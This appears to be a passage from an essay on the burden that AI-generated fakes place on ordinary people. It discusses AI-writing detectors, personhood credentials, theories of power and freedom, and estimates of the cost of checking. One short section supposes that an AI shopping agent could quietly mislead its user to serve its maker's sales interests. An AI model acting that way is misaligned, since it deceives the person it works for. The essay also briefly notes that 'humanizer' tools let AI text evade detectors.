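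Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and signed metadata. People can also protect themselves by taking several photos and keeping the original file and the mug. These steps aren't difficult, but people have to think of them before they know there will be a dispute.

### Accused of using AI

A student accused of plagiarism can look at the passage she supposedly copied, but an AI detector gives her teacher a label or a score, with no source to compare. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, makes this point in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. A student accused of using AI can't check the evidence against her, so she has to produce her own.

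Even an accurate detector will wrongly flag some honest students' work if teachers run enough essays through it. Suppose 20 students in a class of 200 had AI write their essays, and the detector flags 18 of them. The table shows what happens to the 180 who wrote their own.

| False alarm rate | Honest students flagged | AI users flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18 | 1% |
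| 1% | 1.8 | 18 | 9% |
| 5% | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| 15% | 27 | 18 | 60% |

The result also depends on how many students cheat. If only four did, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about two honest students and three or four cheats, so about a third of the students flagged would be innocent.

The risk also grows with every essay. At the same 1% rate, an honest student who hands in 30 essays during her degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are random. If the detector instead reacts to something in her style, she will be flagged repeatedly while most students never are.

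When a text is entirely human, the best detectors now seem to belong in the first two rows of the table. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 summaries from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false alarms from either detector in 200 human-written texts.

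Texts written partly with AI are much harder to judge fairly. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the summaries' prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model was free to do more than correct grammar, and whether these flags are mistakes depends on what a university allows. The researchers then ran the AI-written and AI-edited texts through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI writing, and the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. So a student who openly uses AI to polish her own work can be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it.

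Teachers can reduce false accusations by acting only when a detector labels an essay "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false alarm rates when it counted only essays with that label, and much higher rates when it also counted those labelled "mixed".

### Writers whose style looks suspicious

The best-known figure about AI detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written. Goldbach still cites it, as does Do in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026), but the tools tested date from the first months after ChatGPT's release. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native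 writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, when hardly any of them could have used ChatGPT. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of the manuscripts as AI-written, while four simple statistical methods flagged practically all of them. After a human editor improved the English, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%.

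A student accused on the basis of a detector's result should therefore ask which detector was used. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how much greater the risk is for non-native writers. One of its authors also works for the editing company that supplied the data. The study didn't test Pangram or GPTZero. Karr and colleagues tested both, but not on student essays or on non-native writers as a group, so neither study settles how fair the leading detectors are to a foreign student today.

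Some people do clear their names. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports on a Houston student who received an F for supposedly using AI and won on appeal. Professional writers may not get that chance, because an editor can just stop answering a freelancer's emails, while a university usually has an appeals process. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' detectors flagged them falsely, and who worry about losing work before they can respond.

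Karr and colleagues recommend that teachers look at drafts and revision histories and ask students to explain their work. If each conversation takes 15 minutes, a teacher needs five hours for 20 flagged students and 50 hours for the whole class of 200. But if the teacher talks to everyone, no student is accused, and they all know in advance what they will have to do. It would also catch some of the cheats who used a humanizer.

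### Proving that there is a person

Websites have asked people to prove that they are human for more than 20 years, mostly with CAPTCHAs, small tests such as picking out the pictures that contain a traffic light. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, estimate that people had spent 819 million hours on Google's version, reCAPTCHA. The calculation is simple:

- **Distorted text, 2009 to 2014.** 100 million tests a day at 9.8 seconds each come to 497 million hours.
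- **Checkboxes and pictures, the following nine years.** 100 million tests a day at 3.53 seconds each come to 322 million hours.

The figure of 100 million a day dates from 2010. The researchers assume it never changed, which they consider cautious because the web has grown a lot. The 3.53 seconds come from about 3,600 people at a Californian university, most of them young and on a fast connection, so other people probably take longer. At $7.50 an hour, roughly the US minimum wage, the total time is worth $6.1 billion. A person who solves one test a day spends only about 21 minutes a year on them, which may be why few people complain.

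The time people spend on these tests achieves less and less. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every test of the newer type with no more attempts than a person needs. Meanwhile, the tests have become harder for people. Porcelli also cites an estimate that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, though this includes harmless programs such as search engine crawlers.

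### Showing that you are human without saying who you are

A site could ask for a passport instead, but then it would know exactly who its visitors are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a person. It would work like this:

1. A woman goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows evidence that she is a real person. This has to involve something offline, such as a passport or a visit, because AI can't turn up at a counter.
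2. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before, then puts one on her phone.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true, here "I hold a valid credential", without revealing anything else.
4. The forum knows her by a pseudonym that works only there. If she tries to open a second account, the forum can tell that someone has already used this credential, but not whose it is.
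5. On another site she has a different pseudonym. The two sites can't link them, even with the issuer's help.
6. The credential expires after a while, and she has to renew it, which limits the use of stolen ones.

Porcelli describes a version for the EU, where every member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet. An issuer would check the wallet once and sign a batch of tokens without seeing them, much as someone can sign a sheet inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The woman's browser would then use up one token at each site. The site could verify the signature, but the issuer wouldn't recognise the token. This is still a proposal and needs an issuer willing to run it.

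The credential would prove fairly little. A person can hold one and still lie, or let an AI model write all her posts. It wouldn't help a mother decide whether the caller is her son, because a human scammer could hold one too. But the credential would make it hard for one scammer to open ten thousand accounts, which matters a lot for fake reviews and automated comments.

Adler and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on passports would shut many of them out. Older people may find such a system hard to use. Issuers could accept other kinds of evidence, but each has its own problems. The company World says it has verified about 18 million people by scanning their irises, but many people won't want to give a private company a scan of their eyes.

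The privacy protection covers only the credential, so sites can still track the woman through her browser or network address. She may not trust the mathematics enough to risk criticising her government. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics.

Issuers would have a lot of power even if they never learned what anyone did online. They could decide who gets a credential and which sites may use it, or secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues therefore want outside audits and several competing issuers. But with ten issuers, one person can collect ten credentials, which loosens the limit on fake accounts. People can also rent out their credentials, as happened with an earlier system called Idena.

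Adler and colleagues suggest that sites ask for credentials only for extra features and leave basic access open, to avoid excluding people. That is easy while few people have credentials. If nearly everyone had them, accounts without them would look suspicious, as unsigned photos would, and a forum couldn't tell a refugee with no passport from a bot.

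## Whether constant checking takes power from people

A forum that keeps out a refugee because she has no passport takes an option away from her. Most checking does not remove options. If the woman who got the parcel text lost any power that day, she lost it without anyone taking a choice away from her.

### The argument

The case for saying that she did lose power goes like this:

1. A person's power is what she can reliably bring about with the limited time and knowledge she has.
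2. When any message, picture or answer may be fake or wrong, she has to spend time on checks. If she skips a check, or it settles nothing, she has to act on knowledge she can't depend on.
3. With less time and less dependable knowledge, she can reliably bring about less.
4. So constant checking can shrink her power even though every option stays formally open.

Few people would deny that checks take time and sometimes end without an answer, but the definition of power is easier to dispute. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes a common intuition that power is the capacity to help cause what happens. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly argued that people don't show power when they get what they want without doing anything. On that view, being surrounded by honest strangers rather than liars makes a woman luckier but not more powerful.

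That seems right about a parcel that arrives whatever she does. It is less convincing about choosing a heater, because she acts to get a result and her actions now produce it less often. A driver on an icy road has the same car and skill as in summer but can't stop as quickly, and it would be odd to call this only bad luck.

Not every loss of power is a loss of freedom, or something anyone has to correct. Theories of freedom differ a good deal on whether constant checking makes people less free.

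### Freedom as being left alone

The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are free to the extent that others don't interfere with their choices. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains this with Berlin's image of doors. Every option should be an open door, including the ones a person doesn't intend to use. Someone can interfere by shutting a door, attaching a penalty to it or lying about where it leads.

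A scammer who fools the woman therefore interferes with her, because he lies about what her payment will do. But if every message that day was genuine, nobody interfered with her, however long she spent checking. Nobody set out to impose the checking on her, and scammers would much rather she didn't do it, although one could call it a penalty on her choices.

According to Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024), some philosophers in Berlin's tradition think people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. On this view, if 1% of the woman's messages are fake and she catches most of them, she is only slightly less free than before.

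This tradition can count a bit more as lost freedom if we consider combinations of choices, as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer do for people living under threat. The woman can trace the mayor's video, study the reviews or help her daughter with her homework, but perhaps not all three in one evening. She never had time for everything, though, so only the extra time she spends because of deceivers could count as lost freedom, and nobody knows how much that is.

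### A doorkeeper who never shuts the door

Pettit thinks that people need more than open doors to be free. If a doorkeeper could shut any door whenever he liked, people would get through only because he let them, even if he never shut one. Pettit compares them to a slave who can do as he pleases, but only for as long as his master stays kind.

For Pettit, one agent dominates another if he can interfere in her choices more or less at will, even if he never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theories of domination share this idea of power without control or limits. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, and his test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

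This explains why it matters that the woman was exposed to deception all day, even if nobody deceived her. But domination requires someone who dominates, and it is hard to identify who that is in her case. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes power that somebody already has over a person from power that somebody might one day gain, and counts only existing power as domination. A scammer who has never heard of the woman, and whose text does nothing unless she believes it, doesn't control her choices the way a master or an employer can.

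Philosophers have argued about a similar case, a mugger in a park. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates his victim. Gädeke (2020) points out in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that if the mugger dominates everyone he could point his gun at, that may include a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is threatening, domination is no different from interference. Gädeke concludes that domination requires laws or social norms that back one person's power over another, as marriage laws once did for husbands. A scammer who texts a stranger and moves on has no such backing. If being able to send a text were enough for domination, he would dominate everyone with a phone.

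Laborde also thinks that muggers don't dominate people where the law works, because a mugger there can't reasonably expect to find allies or escape punishment. Scammers often can, since sellers recruited fake reviewers in Facebook groups and the woman has little chance of finding whoever sent a fake text. Laborde's middle category, contingent domination, covers people whom the law protects only patchily. But her examples are police violence against Black men and sexual assault of women, where prejudice leads colleagues or courts to excuse the attackers. Hardly anyone excuses scammers, and slow or weak enforcement is a different problem from prejudice.

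The idea of domination can also become too broad. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. Simpson argues that they dominate him even though none could do it alone, and that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because everyone lives among people who could gang up on them. Pettit replies that people who might form a group are not yet an agent with power. But a café full of hostile racists does dominate a customer if each of them knows that the others would join in taunting him. By that standard, an organised scam ring might dominate a man it has been pressing for money for weeks, but thousands of unconnected scammers don't jointly dominate the woman.

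### Companies, teachers and editors

The companies that equip scammers are easier to identify, but a firm that sells a voice-cloning tool doesn't itself lie to the people scammers target. Pettit recognises that some arrangements make it easier for some people to dominate others. But this adds little to the case against the firm if the scammers who use its tool don't dominate their targets.

A company whose answers the woman reads directly is more like the doorkeeper. A search company could change its summaries of a shop or a medicine, and she would probably never know. Pettit takes interference to be something an agent does knowingly, so deliberately misleading her would count, but an honest mistake would not. How far the company dominates her then depends on what stops it from misleading her. Courts are one outside control, and the Munich order against Google shows that they can sometimes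 act.

Pettit's theory applies most clearly to people who have to prove they are genuine. A teacher who can fail a student because of a detector's score, with no appeal, has power over that particular student and knows it. The student has reason to please the teacher, even if the teacher never accuses anyone. A freelance writer who can't appeal against an editor's suspicion is in a similar position.

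Pettit's 2026 paper responds to a book by Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic complaint is about ranking below other people, which can include getting less respect than they do for no good reason. That complaint fits a writer whom editors distrust because of her style, but not really someone who gets a scam text, since the scammer sends the same text to everyone.

Much of the everyday burden of checking fits better under another part of Pettit's theory. He thinks a free society must also prevent a lack of health, resources or information from blocking people's basic choices. One of his examples is a new technology that makes hard-earned skills redundant. He is probably thinking of skills people use at work, but the skill of spotting a scam by its bad spelling has also become redundant. On this view, people can ask the state for help even if nobody has wronged them, because the state may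 be the only bystander able to fix the problem.

### Whether fear is part of the loss

Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner treat unfreedom as a fact that doesn't depend on how people feel. Someone can be a slave without knowing it, or be free and wrongly believe she is a slave. Many people are afraid of scams, but on this view their fear doesn't by itself show that they are less free.

Laborde agrees about slavery, but thinks that under contingent domination a well-founded fear can itself be part of being unfree. One reason is that a person's risk depends on which group we count her in. The average risk of police violence is a poor guide to the risk a young Black man faces in a particular neighbourhood, and he and the people around him may know more about that risk than statistics show. But he must be able to share the evidence for his fear with others, and the evidence must not be false.

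If scams are not contingent domination, this argument doesn't apply to them directly, but its standard for evidence is still useful. A woman whose number is on a list of past victims has good reason to fear scams more than most people do. Someone who has only read exaggerated warnings about deepfakes also feels a real burden, but that fear is weak evidence of anything beyond the warnings.

Fear also changes what people do. Laborde gives the example of a lodger whose landlord could evict her at any time. The lodger doesn't make friends in the neighbourhood and keeps looking for other rooms, so the threat harms her every day even if the landlord never evicts her.

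### What people give up to stay safe

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, a way of judging how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Functionings are the things people actually do and are, such as seeing friends or being healthy. Wolff and de-Shalit also consider risk and argue that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning".

The Fairness Foundation quotes an account of insecurity in which people are at a disadvantage when one of their functionings becomes insecure against their will. They are also at a disadvantage if they can secure one functioning only by putting other functionings at risk, in a way that other people don't have to.

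Many of the precautions people take against deception also take something from them. A man who sends unknown callers to voicemail protects his savings but may miss a call from the hospital. A witness who removes the credential from her video is harder to trace, but people are less likely to believe her. A blind man who doesn't trust an AI tool to read his bank letter and asks a neighbour instead gets a more reliable reading but loses some privacy. These losses count even if no scammer ever calls and no one dominates the people who bear them.

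If everybody had to spend the same ten minutes a day on checks, though, nobody would be making sacrifices that others avoid. The idea applies better to people who find checking unusually hard. Their disadvantages may also worsen one another. Someone with a poor internet connection may find it harder to check a message, lose money to a scam, and then be unable to afford a better connection.

Wolff says that a person's opportunities depend on her abilities, her money and other property, and how her society works. Generative AI has mostly changed the last of these. The woman sees as well and has as much money as she did five years ago, but the messages and reviews around her have become less dependable. Teaching her to spot fakes is meant to make up for this by improving her abilities. That may be worth doing, but it would be strange to treat the problem as her shortcoming.

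### Thinking about the threat instead of the choice

In *Living in Anticipation* (2022), the political theorist Alice Baderin writes about what people do to ward off threats that may never happen. One of her examples is an undocumented migrant who takes expensive taxis because driving might take them through a police checkpoint. Baderin calls the problem anticipatory injustice.

One harm is that some people unfairly have to spend money, time and energy now on their future safety. The other is that they lose what she calls insulated agency, the freedom to make a choice for reasons relevant to that choice. People should be able to make decisions about religion for religious reasons and, at least sometimes, to choose a meal because it tastes good. Someone under constant threat has to treat many choices as ways of managing the threat.

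The woman shopping for a heater has to consider whether the reviewers exist before she can think about warmth, noise and price, which is a small loss. A mother who hears her son crying on the phone loses something more important if she has to test whether it is really him before comforting him. Baderin describes a similar loss for parents of disabled children, who may work so hard to shield a child from prejudice that they have less time for fun together.

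Her examples also include what Fiona Vera-Gray and Liz Kelly call women's safety work. Women plan their route home, choose their seat on the bus with care and adjust their body language to avoid harassment and violence. Vera-Gray's 2018 book on the subject is subtitled *How Women Trade Freedom for Safety*. A woman who stays at home because of what might happen in the park after dark loses her run, even if nobody forbade her to go and the park was empty.

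Like safety work, checking for fakes takes effort that other people don't notice and leaves people unsure whether they are doing enough. If a woman takes the long way home and nothing happens, she can't tell whether the detour helped. Similarly, someone who deletes a suspicious text rarely finds out whether it was fake. In both cases, when precautions fail, people are quick to ask victims why they didn't take more.

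Checking texts for scams differs from the safety work women do to avoid violence. Most scams threaten people's money, and scam texts reach nearly everyone, whereas women do safety work because of their sex. A filter can also delete a text before anyone sees it, but nothing comparable can remove the threat of violence from a park. Research on safety work therefore supports the claim that precautions can reduce people's freedom even when no attack follows, but it doesn't show that checking parcel texts does comparable harm.

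### Acting through things we don't question

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives another reason why constant doubt might take power from people. He describes a kind of trust in which a person relies on something without questioning whether it will work. An experienced climber doesn't think about her rope, so she can give all her attention to the climb. A beginner relies on the rope just as much but keeps wondering whether it will hold, and climbs worse as a result.

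Nguyen defines trusting X to do something as an attitude of not questioning that X will do it. Someone who trusts a rope to hold accepts that it will and tends to brush aside doubts about it, although good enough evidence can still change her mind. People need this attitude because they don't have enough attention to question everything they use. Trust also lets them treat things outside their minds almost as they treat their own memory. For example, Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added each item.

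One man noticed how much he had trusted other drivers only after one of them lost control and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he couldn't stop worrying about them. Someone who has nearly lost her savings to a fake bank text may be in a similar position. She still needs her phone and still thinks most of her messages are genuine. But she can no longer use the phone without wondering whether to believe what she reads, and that is a loss even on days when she checks nothing.

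Even so, not all trust is worth keeping, and Nguyen stresses how vulnerable it makes people. If a chatbot is wrong about medicines one time in ten, the woman is better off questioning it. She may also be better off with a chatbot that needs checking than with none. The argument is more persuasive for things people used to rely on without question, such as a child's voice on the phone.

It also helps explain why a routine such as always calling back is useful, because the mother can rely on it when she can't trust the voice.

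### Control measured in bits

Researchers who work on robots and artificial life have tried to put a number on control. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is what an agent does, and S is what it observes afterwards. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it observes has an empowerment of 0. An agent with two actions that always lead to different observations has an empowerment of 1 bit.

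Suppose the woman can order a quiet heater or a powerful one, but with probability e the listing is wrong and she gets the other kind. Her empowerment is then

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

For e = 0.1, H(e) is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits.

| Chance of getting the wrong heater (e) | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.92 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
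| 0.25 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits |

She can order either heater in every row, but an error rate of 10% removes nearly half her empowerment. At 50%, the outcome no longer depends on which heater she orders.

Suppose she has time for ten separate choices like this in an evening if she doesn't check. Checking would cut the error rate to 1% but leave her time for only five.

| Error rate without checks | Ten choices, no checks | Five choices, all checked |
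|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 25% | 1.9 bits | 4.6 bits |

She should check when the error rate is 25% but not when it is 10%. She loses a lot of control either way, since she would have 10 bits if there were no errors. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured e for everyday choices. The example shows only that the argument is coherent and that power can shrink while the list of options stays the same.

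As a measure, empowerment leaves out much of what matters. Choosing between two heaters and choosing whether to mix two medicines each count as at most one bit. The measure also doesn't distinguish a liar from a computer fault, so we can't use it to tell whether anyone has been wronged, and it doesn't account for worry.

The measure handles deception poorly because it depends on what she observes. If she pays on a fake postage page that thanks her and promises delivery tomorrow, she sees the effect she expected from her click. Her loss shows up only if someone measures again after the parcel fails to arrive. If she gets a wrong answer about tablets, she may never observe the loss.

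The formula also gives 1 bit when e is 1, because someone who knew that the shop always sent the wrong heater could order the other one, but a person who is being fooled doesn't know that.

### Ordinary caution and useful skills

One objection is that everyone has to be careful, and nobody calls locking the front door a loss of power. Baderin partly agrees, since almost everyone takes precautions and dealing with risks is part of running one's own life. But she thinks the pressure to take precautions becomes unjust when it is avoidable, unequal and persistent.

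Checking for fakes is persistent for the many people who say they get scam attempts every day. Much of it is also avoidable, since a platform can test a clip once for everyone who watches it. It is less clearly unequal, because nearly everyone has to do some of it, though it takes some people much more effort. The objection therefore works for a quick look at a tracking page, but it is weaker for a blind man who can't read the leaflet that would confirm a chatbot's answer.

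Checking may also make people more capable. Baderin gives the example of Curtis, who travels with a guide dog and has memorised disability laws and the number of a legal hotline, in case somebody refuses to let him in. This knowledge helps him get what he is entitled to, but other customers get it without learning any law.

Some checking skills are useful beyond scams. Someone who can trace a claim to its source can use that skill for schoolwork or for choosing a doctor. Practice at judging fakes by eye seems less valuable, because AI generators keep changing. People can make up for part of the loss by learning methods that last.

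### People who don't check

Others might reply that most people hardly check anything, so checking can't take up much of their time. This objection has some merit, since people rarely even click the links in AI summaries.

But people who don't check still act on less dependable information. In the heater example, the woman who skipped every check had at most 5.3 bits of control instead of 10. How much this matters depends on the error rate and on what she is deciding. People who never worry about fakes also keep the easy trust that Nguyen describes, so they are harmed, if at all, only by the bad results they get. People who ignore every message, which can be sensible, also miss the genuine ones.

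### Handing the checking to AI

AI can do some of the checking, often better than people can. If a program did this reliably in the background, the woman would get her time back and could stop thinking about fakes, which would answer much of the argument.

She would also depend on the program. If it determines which messages she sees and which reviews she believes, it could mislead her, either by mistake or because its maker wants to sell her something. She would probably not notice, since she uses the program to avoid checking for herself.

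Dependence of this kind isn't always domination. In an example of Pettit's that Simpson retells, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the man asks for a drink right away, the friend refuses, but the man set those terms himself, so the friend doesn't dominate him.

A spam filter can be a bit like that friend, because the woman can look in the spam folder, change the settings or move to another email service. A shopping agent that earns commission from sellers and doesn't show her which heaters it rejected is much less like him. She would be relying on the company's goodwill, which for Pettit is never enough. Something outside the company, such as a law or an independent audit, has to limit what it can do. With such limits, an AI helper could give her more power than she had before,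 rather than only saving her time.

### Whether this is gradual disempowerment

Grey and Segerie include this case in their account of gradual disempowerment, in a scenario where people give up on finding out what is true. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whose 2025 paper made the term well known, focus instead on people losing influence as AI replaces their work and participation. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed both.

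Someone who spends the evening checking messages has nearly the opposite problem, because she has too much to do. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, human time for verification is the scarce resource, so experts paid to verify AI's work could gain bargaining power. The person checking her texts gains none, because nobody pays her for it and she bears most of the risk herself if she stops.

Her case would be an example of gradual disempowerment if the burden of checking also made people less able to act together, which could happen. Residents who can't find out whether the mayor told them to stop drinking the tap water can't hold him responsible for the instruction, and people who are tired of checking may stop following local politics. There is little evidence so far that this is happening on a large scale, and the warnings in the 2024 experiments mostly left people's trust in institutions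 unchanged.

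## How the burden can be measured

How much power people lose to constant checking depends partly on how much checking they do, and nobody has a good figure for that. Researchers' closest estimates are for two older nuisances, security advice and spam email. Like the estimate of CAPTCHA hours, these multiply a few seconds or minutes by a huge number of people, so a small change in an assumption can change the result a lot.

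### One minute a day

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational, because following it would cost them more than it saves. Advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is how much the advice lowers a person's chance of becoming a victim that year, and H is the harm to a victim, including the time it takes to sort things out. An individual's risk is hard to estimate, so Herley worked with totals for the whole United States. His main example was the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing sites.

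1. He valued an hour at $14.50, twice the federal minimum wage. With about 180 million American adults online, one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion.
2. If they all spent one minute a day reading web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year.
3. He and a colleague had put American phishing losses at $60 million a year. Even advice that ended phishing completely would therefore save only 33 cents per person.
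4. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for about 2.6 minutes. Advice that takes longer than that each year costs people more than phishing does.

Herley used the plain minimum wage in the last step. At $14.50 an hour, the allowance would be 1.4 minutes, which strengthens his case.

He also made the comparison in time alone. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so if each victim needed ten hours to recover, the average was 2.2 minutes a year per user. A user who spent 365 minutes a year avoiding phishing would spend 164 times that average.

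Everyone who follows a piece of daily advice spends time and effort on it, but only the few who would have become victims benefit, so advice about rare threats is seldom worthwhile. Advice is more likely to be worth following if it is aimed at people at high risk or, like the rule of calling back before sending money, applies only in unusual situations.

One of Herley's assumptions fits today's scams badly. He thought users mainly risked losing time, because in 2009 American banks refunded nearly all losses from transfers a customer hadn't authorised. But in about half of the 2025 scams that people described to Gallup, the victim personally sent the money, and in two thirds of all the scams described, the victim recovered none of it.

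The test is also better suited to new advice than to checks people already do. Phishers took the $60 million from a population that was already somewhat careful. If everyone had stopped being careful, the losses would have been higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### The same sum with today's losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a first figure for AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is $3.34 for each of the 267 million adults in the United States. At the average wage used in the phishing example, $34.55 an hour, $3.34 would pay for just under six minutes of checking a year.

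The table repeats the calculation with other loss figures and with Herley's hourly value. It assumes that checking would prevent all the losses, so each result is the most checking time that the money alone could justify.

| Losses counted | Total | Per adult | Time a year at $34.55 an hour | Time a year at $14.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related, reported to the FBI | $0.89 billion | $3.34 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
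| AI-related, Consumer Federation of America's estimate | $6.3 billion | $24 | 41 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | $78 | 2.3 hours | 5.4 hours |
| All scams, Gallup's estimate | $68 billion | $254 | 7.4 hours | 17.5 hours |
| All fraud, the FTC's highest estimate (2024) | $195.9 billion | $733 | 21 hours | 51 hours |

One minute a day is about six hours a year. That is far more than the allowance in the first two rows and far less than the allowance in the last. The largest allowance is about 500 times the smallest. Herley's method still works, but the result depends almost entirely on which losses are included.

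Much of the difference comes from guesses about how many scams go unreported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts true losses at about seven times what people reported to the FBI, both for AI-related fraud and online crime as a whole. Gallup found that only 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

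Dividing the reported losses by the share of victims who report gives too high a total, because people report large losses more often. According to Gallup, 3% of scams under $125 were reported to the federal authorities, compared with 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Suppose that 100 people lose $100 each and three of them report it, while ten people lose $10,000 each and two report it. The reported losses are $20,300. Five of the 110 victims reported, so dividing by that share gives about $447,000, but the true total is $110,000.

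The FTC's estimates of how much people aged 60 and over lose to scams vary widely with the method. This group reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC thinks the true figure could be anywhere from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

Gallup avoids the problem by asking a representative sample about their losses, whether or not they reported them. But only about 300 of its respondents had lost money themselves, and a few very large losses pull up the average. The margin of error on its estimate of $68 billion in losses runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Banks, phone companies and Meta helped pay for the survey, though the loss estimate is a fairly simple multiplication that anyone can repeat.

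Another weakness of the AI-related figure is that it depends on victims knowing whether a scammer used AI. The FBI notes that investment scams took over $8 billion in total but only $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is quite likely, but the gap doesn't prove it, since many of the other scammers may not have used AI. Some complaints may also mention AI only because a fake investment promised profits from AI trading.

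In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, as far as people could tell. If those scams cost as much on average as the others, they would account for about $8 billion in losses. This is close to the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion, but both figures depend on what victims noticed.

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to check her messages should count all the scams that checking could stop, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If she compared all her checking time with only the AI-related losses, checking would look far more wasteful than it is. To find out what AI has added, she would need to know the extra checking time and the extra losses it has caused, and nobody has measured either.

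### The spam ratio

Economists have compared the burden of spam with what spammers earn from it. Herley gives the example of a campaign of 350 million spam messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours. At $14.50 an hour, that is about $28,000, or ten times the sales.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. They call the ratio of these two figures, about 100 to 1, the externality ratio. In an earlier draft, they put the ratio for spam at three times that for car theft and at least 100 times that for pollution from cars.

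The economist Joshua Gans broke down the costs of spam in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). About $14 billion was the time people spent deleting spam that got past their filters, at five seconds a message and $25 an hour. Another $6.5 billion was spending on anti-spam technology. After asking around, Gans thought one second a message was more realistic, which cuts the cost of people's time to $2.8 billion and the ratio to about 47 to 1. Spam is very wasteful on either assumption, but nobody had timed enough people to settle which was right.

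A version for AI-generated scams and fakes would need at least four kinds of data:

- how many of them reach people after filtering
- how long people spend on each one, and on genuine items they check because fakes exist
- what companies spend on filters, detectors and staff who review doubtful cases
- what the people who send the fakes earn from them.

Researchers worked out how much spammers earned by infiltrating their networks. That would be harder with thousands of small groups using ordinary AI tools, so reported losses could stand in for earnings at first. If AI made every American adult spend one extra minute a week on checks, the time would be worth about $8 billion a year at the average wage. That is nine times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, but only 1.3 times the Consumer Federation's estimate. The extra minute is invented, so these ratios only illustrate the calculation.

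A high ratio is also easy to misread. If scammers learned to steal twice as much from the same number of messages, the ratio would fall even though people would be worse off. The ratio is therefore better for measuring waste than total harm. It makes little sense for chatbots, because the person who has to check the answer also gets some use from it.

### What belongs in the account

Time spent checking is only part of the burden. A fuller account would also include worry, money spent on protection, genuine items people mistakenly reject, and activities they give up.

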